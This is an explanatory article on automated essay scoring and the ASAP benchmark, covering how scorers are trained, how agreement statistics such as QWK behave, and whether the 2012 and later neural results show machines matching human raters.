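# Can Neural Essay Scorers That Match Human Grades on the ASAP Benchmark Replace Human Raters?

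## What is the ASAP benchmark and how do neural networks learn to score essays?

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to grade writing. The idea goes back to 1966, when the American educational psychologist Ellis Page argued that it was feasible. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, began using its e-rater program commercially in February 1999, according to *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (Chakravarty, 2025). Since 2012, researchers have mostly compared their programs on ASAP, a collection of American school essays named after the competition that produced it, the Automated Student Assessment Prize.

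An automated scorer is a program that reads an essay and outputs a grade. A neural scorer is one that runs on a neural network, including the large language models behind chatbots. Several neural scorers now agree with ASAP's human grades about as closely as two human raters agree with each other, and people often take this as a sign that the programs could replace the raters. To judge whether that follows, one has to know where the human grades came from and how a program learns to reproduce them.

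### How large exams grade essays

A large exam may employ hundreds of raters, and a student's grade should not depend on which of them scores the essay. Every rater has to apply the rubric, the written criteria for each score level, to every response in the same way (ETS, 2010).

In the first ASAP task, students wrote a letter to their local newspaper about the effects of computers on people, and raters gave each letter a single score from 1 to 6. *Automated Essay Scoring* (Li and Ng, 2024) reprints the rubric, which asks raters to weigh the support for the writer's position, the organisation, the fluency and the awareness of an audience. A letter at level 3 has reasons with minimal elaboration and few transitions, while at level 4 the reasons are "adequately elaborated" and the organisation is satisfactory. The paper also prints a letter that belongs at level 3. The student takes a side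 and gives three reasons, but names a few websites instead of offering an explanation, and uses "so as you can see" three times.

Words like "adequately" and "satisfactory" are vague on their own, so exams train their raters on examples. At the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, scorers first answer the test question themselves. They then discuss the rubric alongside benchmark responses, which are student answers with agreed scores. Next, they grade a practice pack, discuss the results, and grade another pack to qualify. Massachusetts grades essays separately for idea development, on a scale of up to five points, and English conventions, on a scale of up to three. ETS warned that knowing the subject is not enough, and its programs appoint experienced raters as scoring leaders, who need the qualities of a good mentor.

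To check the result, exam programs have two people independently score the same essay. State programs typically do this for only 10 to 20 per cent of responses, according to Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency*, written for the scoring company Measurement Incorporated. That is enough to report human-human agreement, the agreement between the two people's scores.

An essay with two scores needs a rule for combining them into one official grade, called the resolved score. Perelman (2024), a writing scholar at MIT and long-standing critic of machine scoring, describes the usual practice in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*. If the scores are identical or one point apart, the resolved score is their sum, so a 4 and a 5 make a 9. If they are further apart, as with a 3 and a 5, one or two supervisors reread the essay. Perelman found that only one of the eight ASAP sets follows this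 practice.

### The 2012 prize

All this costs money and takes time. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy, argued that high cost and slow turnaround lead many school systems to replace essays with multiple-choice questions, as Roland reported when the foundation announced its prize. The foundation hoped fast automated scoring would bring more writing back into state tests. Most states were then preparing new tests for the Common Core, a shared set of curricular goals in English and mathematics. Two federally funded groups of states that were developing those tests backed the competition.

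The essay phase had two parts. In the first, nine established scoring engines graded the same essays. Education Week (2012) listed their developers: American Institutes for Research, Carnegie Mellon University, CTB/McGraw-Hill, ETS, Measurement Inc., MetaMetrics, Pacific Metrics, Pearson Knowledge Technologies and Vantage Learning. Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron, presented the results on April 16, 2012, in a paper with Ben Hamner. They concluded that the engines scored essays similarly to human raters.

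The second part was an open contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data prediction competitions. It drew about 250 participants, and three teams shared $100,000. *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced* (Quillen, 2012) noted that none of the winners had a background in education. The top team was a British particle physicist, a German graduate student and a data analyst at the US National Weather Service. They won because their program's scores came closest to the grades trained raters had already given.

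Scoring programs "do not independently assess the merits of an essay", the foundation explained in the news release, which is preserved as Getting Smart's *Hewlett Foundation Announces Winners of Essay Scoring Technology Competition*. They predict how a person would have scored it. The foundation added that in classrooms the software was meant to help teachers, not replace them. For state exams, it hoped the programs would reproduce the raters' scores with much less time and money, so it had replacing raters, though not teachers, in mind from the start.

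### The eight prompts

The organisers did not draw a representative sample of school writing. A project manager told Perelman that the team had spent three months asking every state for long essays, and that some of the essays they received were shorter than they had wanted. They collected eight sets from six states. ASAP papers call each set a "prompt" and number them from 1 to 8. The mean lengths in the table are for the training essays and come from Shermis and Hamner, and the counts of public essays come from Chakravarty.

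| Prompt | Grade | Task | Mean words | Public essays | Resolved score range | How two scores became one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Persuasive letter on the effects of computers | 366 | 1,783 | 2–12 | Sum of two equal or adjacent scores |
| 2 | 10 | Persuasive essay on library censorship | 381 | 1,800 | 1–6 (content and style); 1–4 (conventions) | First rater's score alone |
| 3 | 10 | Response to a text: how the setting affects a cyclist | 109 | 1,726 | 0–3 | Disputed: higher score, or third rater |
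| 4 | 10 | Response to a text: why a story ends as it does | 94 | 1,772 | 0–3 | Disputed: higher score, or third rater |
| 5 | 8 | Response to a text: the mood of a memoir | 122 | 1,805 | 0–4 | Higher of the two |
| 6 | 10 | Response to a text: obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building | 154 | 1,800 | 0–4 | Higher of the two |
| 7 | 7 | Story about patience | 171 | 1,569 | 0–24 | Sum, whatever the gap |
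| 8 | 10 | Story about laughter | 622 | 723 | 0–60 | Sum, with a third rater for some essays |

"Essay" is a broad term in ASAP. Responses to five of the eight prompts averaged fewer than 175 words, and Perelman objects that the raters of Prompts 3 to 6 were grading comprehension, not writing.

The rules in the last column give different results from the same pair of scores. Suppose the first rater gives a 2 and the second a 3. Adding the scores gives a 5, which shows that the essay falls between two grades. Using only the first rater's score gives a 2, and taking the higher score gives a 3. Taking the higher score also raises grades overall. On the test essays for Prompt 5, the two raters' scores averaged 2.31 and 2.35, while the resolved scores averaged 2.51.

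Accounts differ on how scores were resolved for Prompts 3 and 4. Shermis and Hamner describe a third rater who settled disagreements. Perelman found no third-rater scores in the public data and no pair of scores more than one point apart. Where the two raters differed, the resolved score was the higher one. Both accounts could be right if the third rater was needed only for wider gaps, which never occurred in the public essays. The averages support Perelman's finding. On Prompt 3, the raters' means were 1.79 and 1.73, and the resolved mean was 1.90, which is consistent with taking the higher score.

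Sources disagree on the size of the collection. Perelman counts 22,029 essays, *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) gives "over 21,000", and the foundation told the press that contestants had 16,000. Chakravarty gives 12,876 in the text of his dissertation, but the sets in his own table add up to 12,978. Much of the variation arises because sources count different sets of essays. The organisers published scores only for the training set, about 60 per cent of the total. Sources also disagree, to a lesser extent, on score ranges. For Prompt 7, Perelman gives a top score of 24, while *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) gives 30.

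The text that researchers download also differs slightly from what the raters graded. The organisers' files are missing all paragraph marks, so every essay appears as one block. To protect the students, the organisers replaced names and other identifying words with codes, but some words that identified no one were replaced too. The letter that Li and Ng reprint begins "@CAPS1 opinion about computers", where the student presumably wrote "MY".

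The organisers never released the scores for the test essays. Later researchers therefore test their programs by cross-validation on the essays with public scores, as Seuti and Ray Choudhury point out. They split these essays into parts, usually five, train on most of them, test on a part the program has not seen, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), an agreement statistic that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size and corrects for chance. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

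Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2025) present a successor, ASAP 2.0, in *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality*. The new dataset has about 25,000 argumentative essays and adds student demographic data, consistent rubrics and the source texts to address the original's shortcomings.

### How a program learns from human scores

ACT (2026), the company behind the American college admission test of the same name, defines automated scoring as using an algorithm to emulate hand scoring. The algorithm learns to do this through training, which follows the same pattern for most scorers.

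Take the first essay in the public file, which Chakravarty prints. It is a letter on computers for Prompt 1; both raters gave it a 4, and the resolved score is 8. The researcher first rescales the grade to lie between 0 and 1. On a range of 2 to 12, an 8 becomes (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The network turns the words into numbers, passes them through its layers and outputs a guess. Before training the guess is more or less arbitrary, say 0.4, which corresponds to a grade of 6. The squared error is (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Over N essays the quantity to reduce is the average

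L = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the human score of essay i and ŷᵢ is the network's guess. For each of its adjustable weights, the training procedure calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It then takes the next batch of essays, and goes through the whole set many times. When the error on a held-back group of essays stops falling, training ends. The researcher converts the outputs back to the original scale, rounds them, and compares them with human scores on the test essays.

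Training on squared error moves the network towards the average score that raters gave to essays it represents similarly. If half the essays of a certain kind received an 8 and half a 9, the guess with the lowest average squared error is 8.5. Any habit that the raters shared becomes part of the target, and so does the resolution rule. On Prompts 5 and 6, a scorer trained this way therefore learns to predict the higher of the two raters' scores.

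### Types of scorer

The designs differ mainly in how they turn an essay into numbers. In the oldest design, people choose which features of the text the computer measures, such as its length, vocabulary, grammatical patterns or similarity to the wording of the essay task. A statistical method such as linear regression then finds the feature weights that best reproduce the human scores. Some features are quite elaborate. To judge organisation, e-rater checks whether an essay has an introduction, three paragraphs that each make a point with evidence, and a conclusion. (ASAP essays have lost their paragraph marks, so such a check has little information to use.) The main advantage of this design is that a person can inspect the features and their weights. The drawback is the labour of devising the features, and Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) list avoiding that labour among the attractions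 of generative AI for scoring.

Neural networks learn their own features. Li and Ng describe a design that Taghipour and Ng introduced in 2016, which first turns each word into a list of numbers. A convolutional layer then detects patterns among a few neighbouring words at a time. A recurrent layer reads the results in order and keeps a running summary, so that the network can relate the end of an essay to its beginning. A last layer turns the summary into a score. Other researchers applied the same idea at two levels, with one network that condenses each sentence and another that condenses the sequence of sentences. These networks start with no knowledge of how essays work, so everything they learn about good writing has to come from the graded essays, of which ASAP has fewer than 2,000 per task.

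BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, eases that shortage. Google trained it to fill in missing words in a vast amount of text, so it already has a working command of English. Researchers add a scoring layer and fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on graded essays. One such scorer, R²BERT, is trained to reduce both the squared error and a ranking error that grows when the network puts a batch of essays in the wrong order. Standard BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). By Chakravarty's count, the longest essay on Prompt 3 fits at 463 tokens, but the longest on Prompt 8 has 1,489, so a scorer has to cut it short or process it in pieces.

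Neural Pairwise Contrastive Regression (NPCR), from 2022, scores essays entirely by comparison. The network takes two essays written for the same task and predicts the difference between their scores. To grade a new essay, it compares that essay with several that already have human scores, adds the predicted difference to each known score, and averages the results. If it predicts that the new essay is one point above an essay scored 8 and two points below an essay scored 10, the estimates are 9 and 8, and the grade is 8.5 before rounding.

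None of these designs uses the rubric as input, whether the scorer relies on hand-built features, a recurrent or convolutional network, BERT fine-tuned in the usual way, or NPCR. Each learns from essays and their scores, so the rubric affects it only through the scores that raters gave while using the rubric. The designer of a feature may have had a rubric in mind, but the feature's weight still comes from the scores. A scorer for Prompt 1 is never given the phrase "awareness of audience". If it gives higher scores for that quality, it does so because letters with some textual mark of it tended to get higher grades. Many scorers are not even given the question that the students were answering, an omission Li and Ng find ironic.

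Large language models can score essays without any adjustment to their weights. The researcher gives the model written instructions, the rubric and the essay, and asks for a score. The instructions may include a handful of graded essays or none. Seuti and Ray Choudhury tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout with no graded essays and with five. Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a Llama model the original ASAP rubrics for Prompts 1, 4 and 6, first with all of the 10 to 18 sample essays that came with them, and then with only three, one each of high, medium and low quality. They averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model assigned to it, rather than taking the model's first answer. A 60 per cent chance of a 3 and a 40 per cent chance of a 4 would therefore count as 3.4.

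Researchers have to guess how to prompt the model. Some have told it to act as an English teacher, but Huynh and colleagues point out that, under the scoring guidelines for part of ASAP, raters were not supposed to be teachers. The two approaches also overlap, since researchers can fine-tune a large language model on human scores. Without that training, the model has the rubric's wording but little evidence of how the state's raters applied it. It can learn where they drew the line between a 3 and a 4 only from graded examples, if it is given any.

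## What do agreement statistics measure?

Testing an automated scorer produces a human score and a machine score for each essay. An agreement statistic reduces all these pairs of scores to a single number. Several such statistics are in common use, and they can rank the same two automated scorers in opposite orders.

Suppose two imaginary machines score ten essays that human raters scored from 1 to 4. The erratic machine matches six of the human scores and gives two essays one point too many and two one point too few. The lenient machine adds a point to every human score except a 4, which is already the maximum.

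| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Erratic machine | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Lenient machine | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

### Five statistics

Exact agreement is the share of essays with the same score in both columns. It is 60 per cent for the erratic machine and 20 per cent for the lenient one. Adjacent agreement is the share with scores at most one point apart, so it includes the exact matches. It is 100 per cent for both machines.

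Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two columns of scores follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and a perfect upward line gives 1. Adding a constant to every score in one column leaves r unchanged, so a machine could place every essay several points too high and still have a high correlation. For that reason Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, consider it the wrong measure of a scorer's accuracy. The lenient machine has a correlation of 0.94, which would have been 1 if the scale had not stopped at 4. The erratic machine has a correlation of 0.81.

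Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts exact agreement for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed exact agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The human raters gave 20 per cent of the essays a 1, 30 per cent a 2, 30 per cent a 3 and 20 per cent a 4. The erratic machine used the scores in the same proportions. If it had dealt them out at random, it would have matched the raters on 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 26 per cent of essays on average. Its kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26) = 0.46. The lenient machine's kappa is −0.07, slightly worse than chance. A miss of one point lowers kappa as much as a miss of three.

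QWK, the usual measure on ASAP, also corrects for chance but makes larger misses count for more. Let Oᵢⱼ be the share of essays that the humans scored i and the machine scored j, and let Eᵢⱼ be the share expected by chance. On a scale with k levels,

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)².

The factor (k − 1)² appears in both sums and cancels. The upper sum then becomes the average squared difference between the two scores. The lower sum becomes the average squared difference that would result from shuffling the machine's scores at random among the essays. With x for the human scores, y for the machine's, μ for a mean and σ² for a variance (calculated by dividing by the number of essays), the formula becomes

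QWK = 1 − mean of (x − y)² / [σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²].

For the erratic machine, four misses of one point in ten essays give an average squared difference of 0.4. Both columns have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.05, so randomly shuffling the machine's scores among the essays would give an average squared difference of 2.1. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.4/2.1 = 0.81, which means the machine's squared error is 81 per cent smaller than it would be with shuffled scores. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) reprints a widely used scale of verbal labels on which 0.81 counts as "almost perfect" agreement, although four students in ten received a different grade.

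The lenient machine misses eight essays by a point, which gives 0.8. Its scores have a mean of 3.3 and a variance of 0.61, so shuffling would give 1.05 + 0.61 + 0.64 = 2.30, and QWK is 0.65. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, writes QWK in a form that separates the two sources of loss:

QWK = r × 2σₓσᵧ / [σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²].

The fraction is 1 when the two columns have the same mean and variance, and smaller otherwise. For the lenient machine it is 0.696, and 0.937 × 0.696 = 0.652.

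The next table adds the lenient machine's scores with one point subtracted from each, and the scores of a machine that gives every essay a 2 regardless of its content.

| Machine | Exact | Within one point | Pearson r | Kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 60% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Lenient | 20% | 100% | 0.94 | −0.07 | 0.65 |
| Lenient, minus one point | 80% | 100% | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
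| Always 2 | 30% | 80% | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The lenient machine has the lower QWK of the original two, but it ranks the essays almost perfectly, and after one subtraction it is clearly the better machine. A low QWK with a high correlation therefore points to an easily repaired fault, which is why Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend reporting a rank correlation alongside a measure of agreement. Testing agencies also check for leniency directly. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's machine-scored reading and writing tests, uses the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. The lenient machine's is 0.88, and Texas treats anything beyond 0.15 as a sign of poor performance.

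### The spread of the essays

If we keep only the six essays that the humans scored 2 or 3, the erratic machine matches four of them, so exact agreement rises from 60 to 67 per cent. But QWK falls from 0.81 to 0.71, because the machine's average squared error drops only from 0.40 to 0.33, while the error from shuffling drops from 2.10 to 1.17. The shuffling error drops more because the remaining essays' scores are closer together.

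A scorer can get a higher QWK on essays from a whole state than on essays from a selective school, even if its errors are no larger in the school. This is because the state's essays range from a few confused lines to polished arguments, while most of the school's essays deserve a 3 or a 4. A QWK from one population is therefore a poor guide to the QWK in another.

Doewes and colleagues showed how much QWK can change while exact agreement stays the same. They trained a scorer on ASAP's Prompt 4, where scores run from 0 to 3. It matched 66 per cent of the human scores and had a QWK of 0.765. They then edited the table of results, moving matches between score levels but keeping the total number of matches and every error unchanged. QWK fell to 0.599 when they concentrated the matches on score 1, and rose to 0.855 when they moved that large block of matches to another level. QWK changed because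 the level where most essays fall determines how far the remaining essays lie from them, and so how widely the scores spread.

Critics often call such results paradoxes. In another of their examples, two raters score 1,000 essays and agree on more than 99 per cent of them, but QWK is only 0.488. Both raters gave a 9 to all but five of the essays, and they disagreed on four of those five. If the purpose of the exam is to find the weak essays, a mediocre QWK fairly describes how well the raters did.

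Yannakoudakis and Cummins make a similar complaint using essays that either pass or fail. One machine agrees with the human verdict on 40 per cent of essays and has a kappa of 0.12, while another agrees on 65 per cent and has a kappa of 0. They regard this as a defect in kappa, but zero seems the right value for the second machine. It passes 75 per cent of the essays that the humans passed and 75 per cent of those they failed, so its verdict carries no information about theirs.

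They recommend replacing kappa with the statistician Kilem Gwet's AC coefficient, again with quadratic weights. AC assumes that raters guess only on essays that are hard to score, so it usually subtracts less for chance. It behaves better than kappa when the spread narrows. For the erratic machine, it rises from 0.85 on all ten essays to 0.90 on the middle six, as exact agreement also rises. But the machine that gives every essay a 2 gets an AC of 0.70. QWK's sensitivity to spread is a problem when comparing two datasets, but it comes from the same feature that gives a machine no credit for scoring every essay the same. That feature is useful within a single set of essays, where the human scores are fixed.

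### The length of the scale

Exact agreement gets harder as a scale gets longer, because there are more wrong scores close to the right one. But QWK tends to increase with the number of score levels, while unweighted kappa decreases, according to a 1996 analysis by Brenner and Kliebsch that Perelman cites. Similarly, QWK fell when Yannakoudakis and Cummins took an English exam marked out of 40 and merged neighbouring scores until only three levels remained. Of the measures they compared, QWK was the most sensitive to the change.

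Doewes and colleagues tested this on ASAP by training scorers on the same essays and the same pairs of human scores, but combining each pair in different ways. On Prompt 5, using the mean of the two scores gave a QWK of 0.811 and an unweighted kappa of 0.574. Using the sum gave a QWK of 0.864 and an unweighted kappa of 0.353. Switching from the mean to the sum therefore raised QWK and lowered unweighted kappa without any change in the raters' judgements. Doewes and colleagues point out that anyone who wants a higher QWK can choose the sum. A version of kappa with weights proportional to the size of the disagreement, rather than to its square, changed least.

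The difference probably comes from rounding. A sum is twice a mean, and doubling every score leaves QWK unchanged, because the squared error and the shuffled error both quadruple. But a mean halfway between two grades has to be rounded to one of them, and the machine's prediction loses precision in the same way, whereas a sum is already a whole number.

This helps to explain some of the strangest results of the 2012 competition. On Prompt 7, the story about patience, the nine commercial engines had a median QWK of 0.77, higher than the 0.72 between the two human raters, but their median exact agreement was only 0.12, far below the humans' 0.28. The figures that Perelman collected show the same reversal on Prompts 1 and 8.

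| Prompt | QWK, human–human | QWK, median engine | Exact, human–human | Exact, median engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

These are the three prompts on which the official grade was a sum. On every other prompt, the two statistics favoured the same side.

For Prompt 7, each rater scored on a scale of 0 to 12, and the human figures compare one rater with the other on that scale. The engines had to predict the sum, on a scale of 0 to 24. Suppose the raters gave a story 9 and 10, which makes 19, and an engine predicted 20. That counts as a miss, although half of 20 is exactly what one of the raters gave. The exact agreement of 0.12 therefore makes the engines look worse than they were. The QWK of 0.77, on the other hand, probably makes them look better in comparison with the humans. The two raters'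 errors partly cancel in a sum, and as Uto explains, a scorer usually agrees more closely with such a combined grade than one rater does with another. (Errors in the human grades also limit the QWK that even a perfect scorer could reach.)

Two prompts can have the same QWK but very different rates of exact agreement. On Prompt 3, the human raters had a QWK of 0.77 and agreed exactly on 72 per cent of essays. On Prompt 7, the median engine had the same QWK, but its exact agreement was 12 per cent.

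### Within one point

Vendors and newspapers often report adjacent agreement, which is easy to understand and usually high. On a short scale, it is almost bound to be high. If scores run from 0 to 2, a machine that gives every essay a 1 is always within one point. If they run from 0 to 3, the same machine is off by more than one point only on essays that deserve a 3.

The ASAP raters used scales of four to six levels on Prompts 1 to 6, and nearly every engine in Shermis and Hamner's 2012 comparison exceeded 95 per cent adjacent agreement on those prompts. Perelman left adjacent agreement out of his summary tables because it was often 99 per cent for both humans and machines. The statistic cannot separate good scorers from mediocre ones when almost all of them do that well.

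*CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (EdTech Chronicle, November 2026), a press release from a company that sells an AI grader to teachers, reports that the grader's scores for 1,764 Texas test responses were within one point of the official score 98.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 99.7 per cent for short answers and 96.0 per cent for longer essays, which implies that roughly six in ten responses were short answers. According to the company's product page, *AI STAAR SCR Grader*, short answers are scored from 0 to 2, so a grader that gave every short answer a 1 would always be within one point, beating the reported 99.7 per cent. On the state's 2024 reading and writing tests, some short answers were worth only one point, so any possible score for them would be within one point of the official score.

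The Texas Education Agency's 2024 procedures only partly support the company founder's defense of the measure as the state's own standard for two human raters. On essays, the procedures allowed two raters to differ by one point on each of the rubric's two parts, which had maximum scores of 3 and 2. On short answers, any difference sent the response to an expert.

CoGrader's exact agreement figure of 80.4 per cent is more informative. The company compares it with 63 to 75 per cent between trained raters in Texas. But the responses CoGrader scored came from the state's published scoring guides and rater-training materials. Examples in such materials usually illustrate a particular score, so they are likely to be easier to grade than ordinary responses. The grader also uses the published scoring guides for calibration, so it is important that none of the test responses were among its examples.

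The Hechinger Report described an earlier test by Tamara Tate of the University of California, Irvine, in which ChatGPT scored 89 per cent of a batch of 943 essays within one point of a human grader. It gave exactly the same score only about 40 per cent of the time, whereas human raters match each other exactly about half the time.

### Which essays the machine misjudges

All five statistics depend only on the pairs of scores. If the pairs stay the same, the statistics don't change, regardless of which students the errors affect or how the school will use the scores.

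Suppose the ten essays decide who passes a course. The erratic machine's QWK is 0.81 whether the pass mark is 2 or 3, but its pass/fail decisions are better in one case than the other. If the pass mark is 3, it makes no wrong decisions, because each of its four wrong scores falls on the same side of the pass mark as the human score. If the pass mark is 2, it passes essay 2, which the humans failed, and fails essay 5, which they passed.

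The machine marked down only essays 5 and 10. They may have nothing in common, or they may be the only two in the class with an unconventional structure, which the machine would then mark down in every class it scored. Two human raters who differed by one point on four essays could also have a QWK of 0.81, but their disagreements could come from momentary lapses and fall on different kinds of essay each time. Someone has to reread the essays to tell these cases apart.

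## Have neural scorers matched human raters on ASAP?

Neural scorers have matched human raters on average, but their results vary widely between prompts. NPCR, a 2022 scorer that compares pairs of essays, probably agrees with the official grades better than an additional human rater would on five of the eight prompts. It does worse on Prompts 2, 3 and 4, where every established engine in the 2012 competition also fell short of the human raters.

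### The 2012 results

Shermis and Hamner tested the nine established engines on 304 to 601 essays per prompt. Most of the QWK figures below come from Perelman's summary of their results. The last column and the range for conventions draw on a chapter by Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang in *Technology and Testing* (Drasgow, 2016), which lists how far each engine was above or below the human figure. Bennett works for ETS, which entered one of the engines.

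| Prompt | QWK, human–human | QWK, median engine | QWK, all nine engines | Engines above human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 | 7 |
| 2, content and style | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 | 0 |
| 2, conventions | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 | 7 |
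| 7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 | 7 |

Across the nine rows, human–human QWK averages 0.75 and the median engine's QWK averages 0.74. Shermis's university, Akron, announced that the software had achieved "virtually identical levels of accuracy". The averages fit that description well, but Prompt 6 is the only individual row that comes close.

The open contest on Kaggle produced better programs than the nine established engines. The winning team averaged a QWK of 0.814 and the tenth-placed team 0.784, while the best established engine averaged about 0.78. The organisers published only averages for the contest, so the results don't show whether the winners matched the raters on Prompts 2, 3 and 4.

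Some of the gaps in the table are small enough to be chance. With 500 essays, a QWK near 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Perelman points out that nine engines, nine sets of scores and five statistics give 405 opportunities for a lucky result. Shermis and Hamner reported no significance tests, and Shermis later told a reporter that major vendors had imposed this as a condition. Even a row where all nine engines beat the human–human figure could be due to chance, because their results are not independent. Each row has only one human–human figure, so if the two raters happened to agree unusually little on those test essays, every engine would compare well.

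Bennett and Zhang highlighted every difference of at least 0.10, a threshold they call arbitrary. On QWK, the humans led by that much in 18 of the 81 comparisons and the machines in two, so Bennett and Zhang considered the claim of identical accuracy debatable. The count supports them, but 15 of the 18 large gaps were on Prompts 2, 3 and 4, and six of the 18 came from a single weak engine that an exam program would not choose.

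Their table for exact agreement looks much worse for the machines, with 38 large gaps favouring the humans and two favouring the machines. Of the 38, 24 were on Prompts 1, 7 and 8, where the longer scale of the summed grades puts the machines at a disadvantage, but the other 14 are harder to dismiss. Bennett and Zhang note that a one-point disagreement is not trivial on a scale with only four levels, and QWK gives such disagreements little weight.

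### An unequal comparison

Shermis and Hamner compared the first rater with the second but compared each engine with the resolved score, so the human column and the engine columns measure different things. This is Perelman's main statistical objection. Bennett and Zhang share it and add that the machines' target changed from prompt to prompt. All three describe the usual practice as comparing the machine with each rater separately, then comparing those results with the agreement between the raters.

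Perelman thinks the worst cases are Prompts 3 to 6, where the resolved score was the higher of the two human scores. He compares the engines to a job applicant who scores essays knowing that the employer will check his scores against the higher of two earlier ones. When he is unsure between a 3 and a 4, he can improve his chances of matching by choosing the 4. An applicant checked against only one earlier reader can't improve his chances this way.

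A small calculation shows how much the trick can raise agreement. Suppose an essay's true score, the average it would receive from a very large pool of trained raters, is 3.4, and each rater has a 60 per cent chance of giving it a 3 and a 40 per cent chance of giving it a 4. Two raters then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. The resolved score, which is the higher of the two, is a 3 only if both raters give a 3, which happens 0.6² = 36 per cent of the time. A machine that gives all such essays a 4 therefore matches the resolved score 64 per cent of the time.

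The machine would keep some of that advantage even if the target were the first rater's score alone. By always answering 3, it would match that score 60 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the second rater, because its answer stays the same while the raters' scores vary. For some essays, using the higher score as the target even lowers the machine's agreement. At a true score of 3.2, its best answer matches a single rater 80 per cent of the time but the higher of two scores only 64 per cent.

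Averaged over true scores between 3 and 4, two raters agree 67 per cent of the time. A machine given every true score would match one rater's score 75 per cent of the time and the higher of two raters' scores 80 per cent of the time. Perelman is right that the rule helps machines, but in this example it accounts for less than half of their advantage over human raters.

He is less worried about Prompts 1, 7 and 8, because adding two scores does not push the official grades above the raters' own averages. But a sum is more reliable than one rater's score, which also makes it easier for a machine to predict. The comparison was therefore uneven on seven of the eight prompts.

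Comparing the human raters only with each other is defensible, because each rater's score helped to determine the resolved score. Measuring both raters and machines against the resolved score would give them the same target, but it would inflate the raters' agreement. On Prompt 4, the two raters had QWKs of 0.93 and 0.94 with the resolved score, far above the best engine's 0.81. Much of that agreement was automatic, because whenever the raters agreed with each other, both also agreed with the resolved score. The resolved score is still a sensible target for a machine, since it is the grade that a state would want the machine to reproduce. However, these two choices produce figures that are not directly comparable.

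### The fair test on Prompt 2

Prompt 2, the essay on library censorship, does not have this problem. The first rater's score was the official grade, and the state used the second rater's scores only to check reliability. The second rater and the engines therefore had the same target, which neither influenced.

The second rater clearly outperformed the engines. For content and style, the rater's QWK was 0.80, while the engines' ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. For conventions (grammar, usage, punctuation and spelling), the rater's was 0.76 and the engines' ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. The second rater also had higher exact agreement, matching the first rater on 76 per cent of the content scores and 73 per cent of the conventions scores, compared with 70 and 69 per cent for the best engine.

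This is stronger evidence than the size of the gaps suggests. As in the calculation above, a machine that gave every essay its true score would predict the first rater's scores better than a second rater would, because the second rater adds errors of their own. The engines had that potential advantage, and they had also trained on about 1,800 officially graded essays, from which they could learn how strict the first raters were. They still predicted the first rater's scores less well than the second rater did.

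The result for Prompt 2 does not establish that raters would outperform the engines in a fair comparison on every task, because it comes from only one task in one state. Prompt 2 is closer to what most people call an essay than the short answers on Prompts 3 to 6 are. But Prompt 1 is also a persuasive task of similar length, and the engines did much better there.

### Ten years of neural scorers

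Researchers began using neural networks for essay scoring after the competition. In 2016 Taghipour and Ng, like several other teams, compared their network's performance with human–human QWK. Exceeding that figure became the informal definition of matching human raters.

Progress since then has been slow despite a succession of new designs. Uto trained a standard BERT scorer on each prompt and obtained an average QWK of 0.752, 0.06 below the 2012 Kaggle winner. NPCR reached 0.817, 0.003 above that winner.

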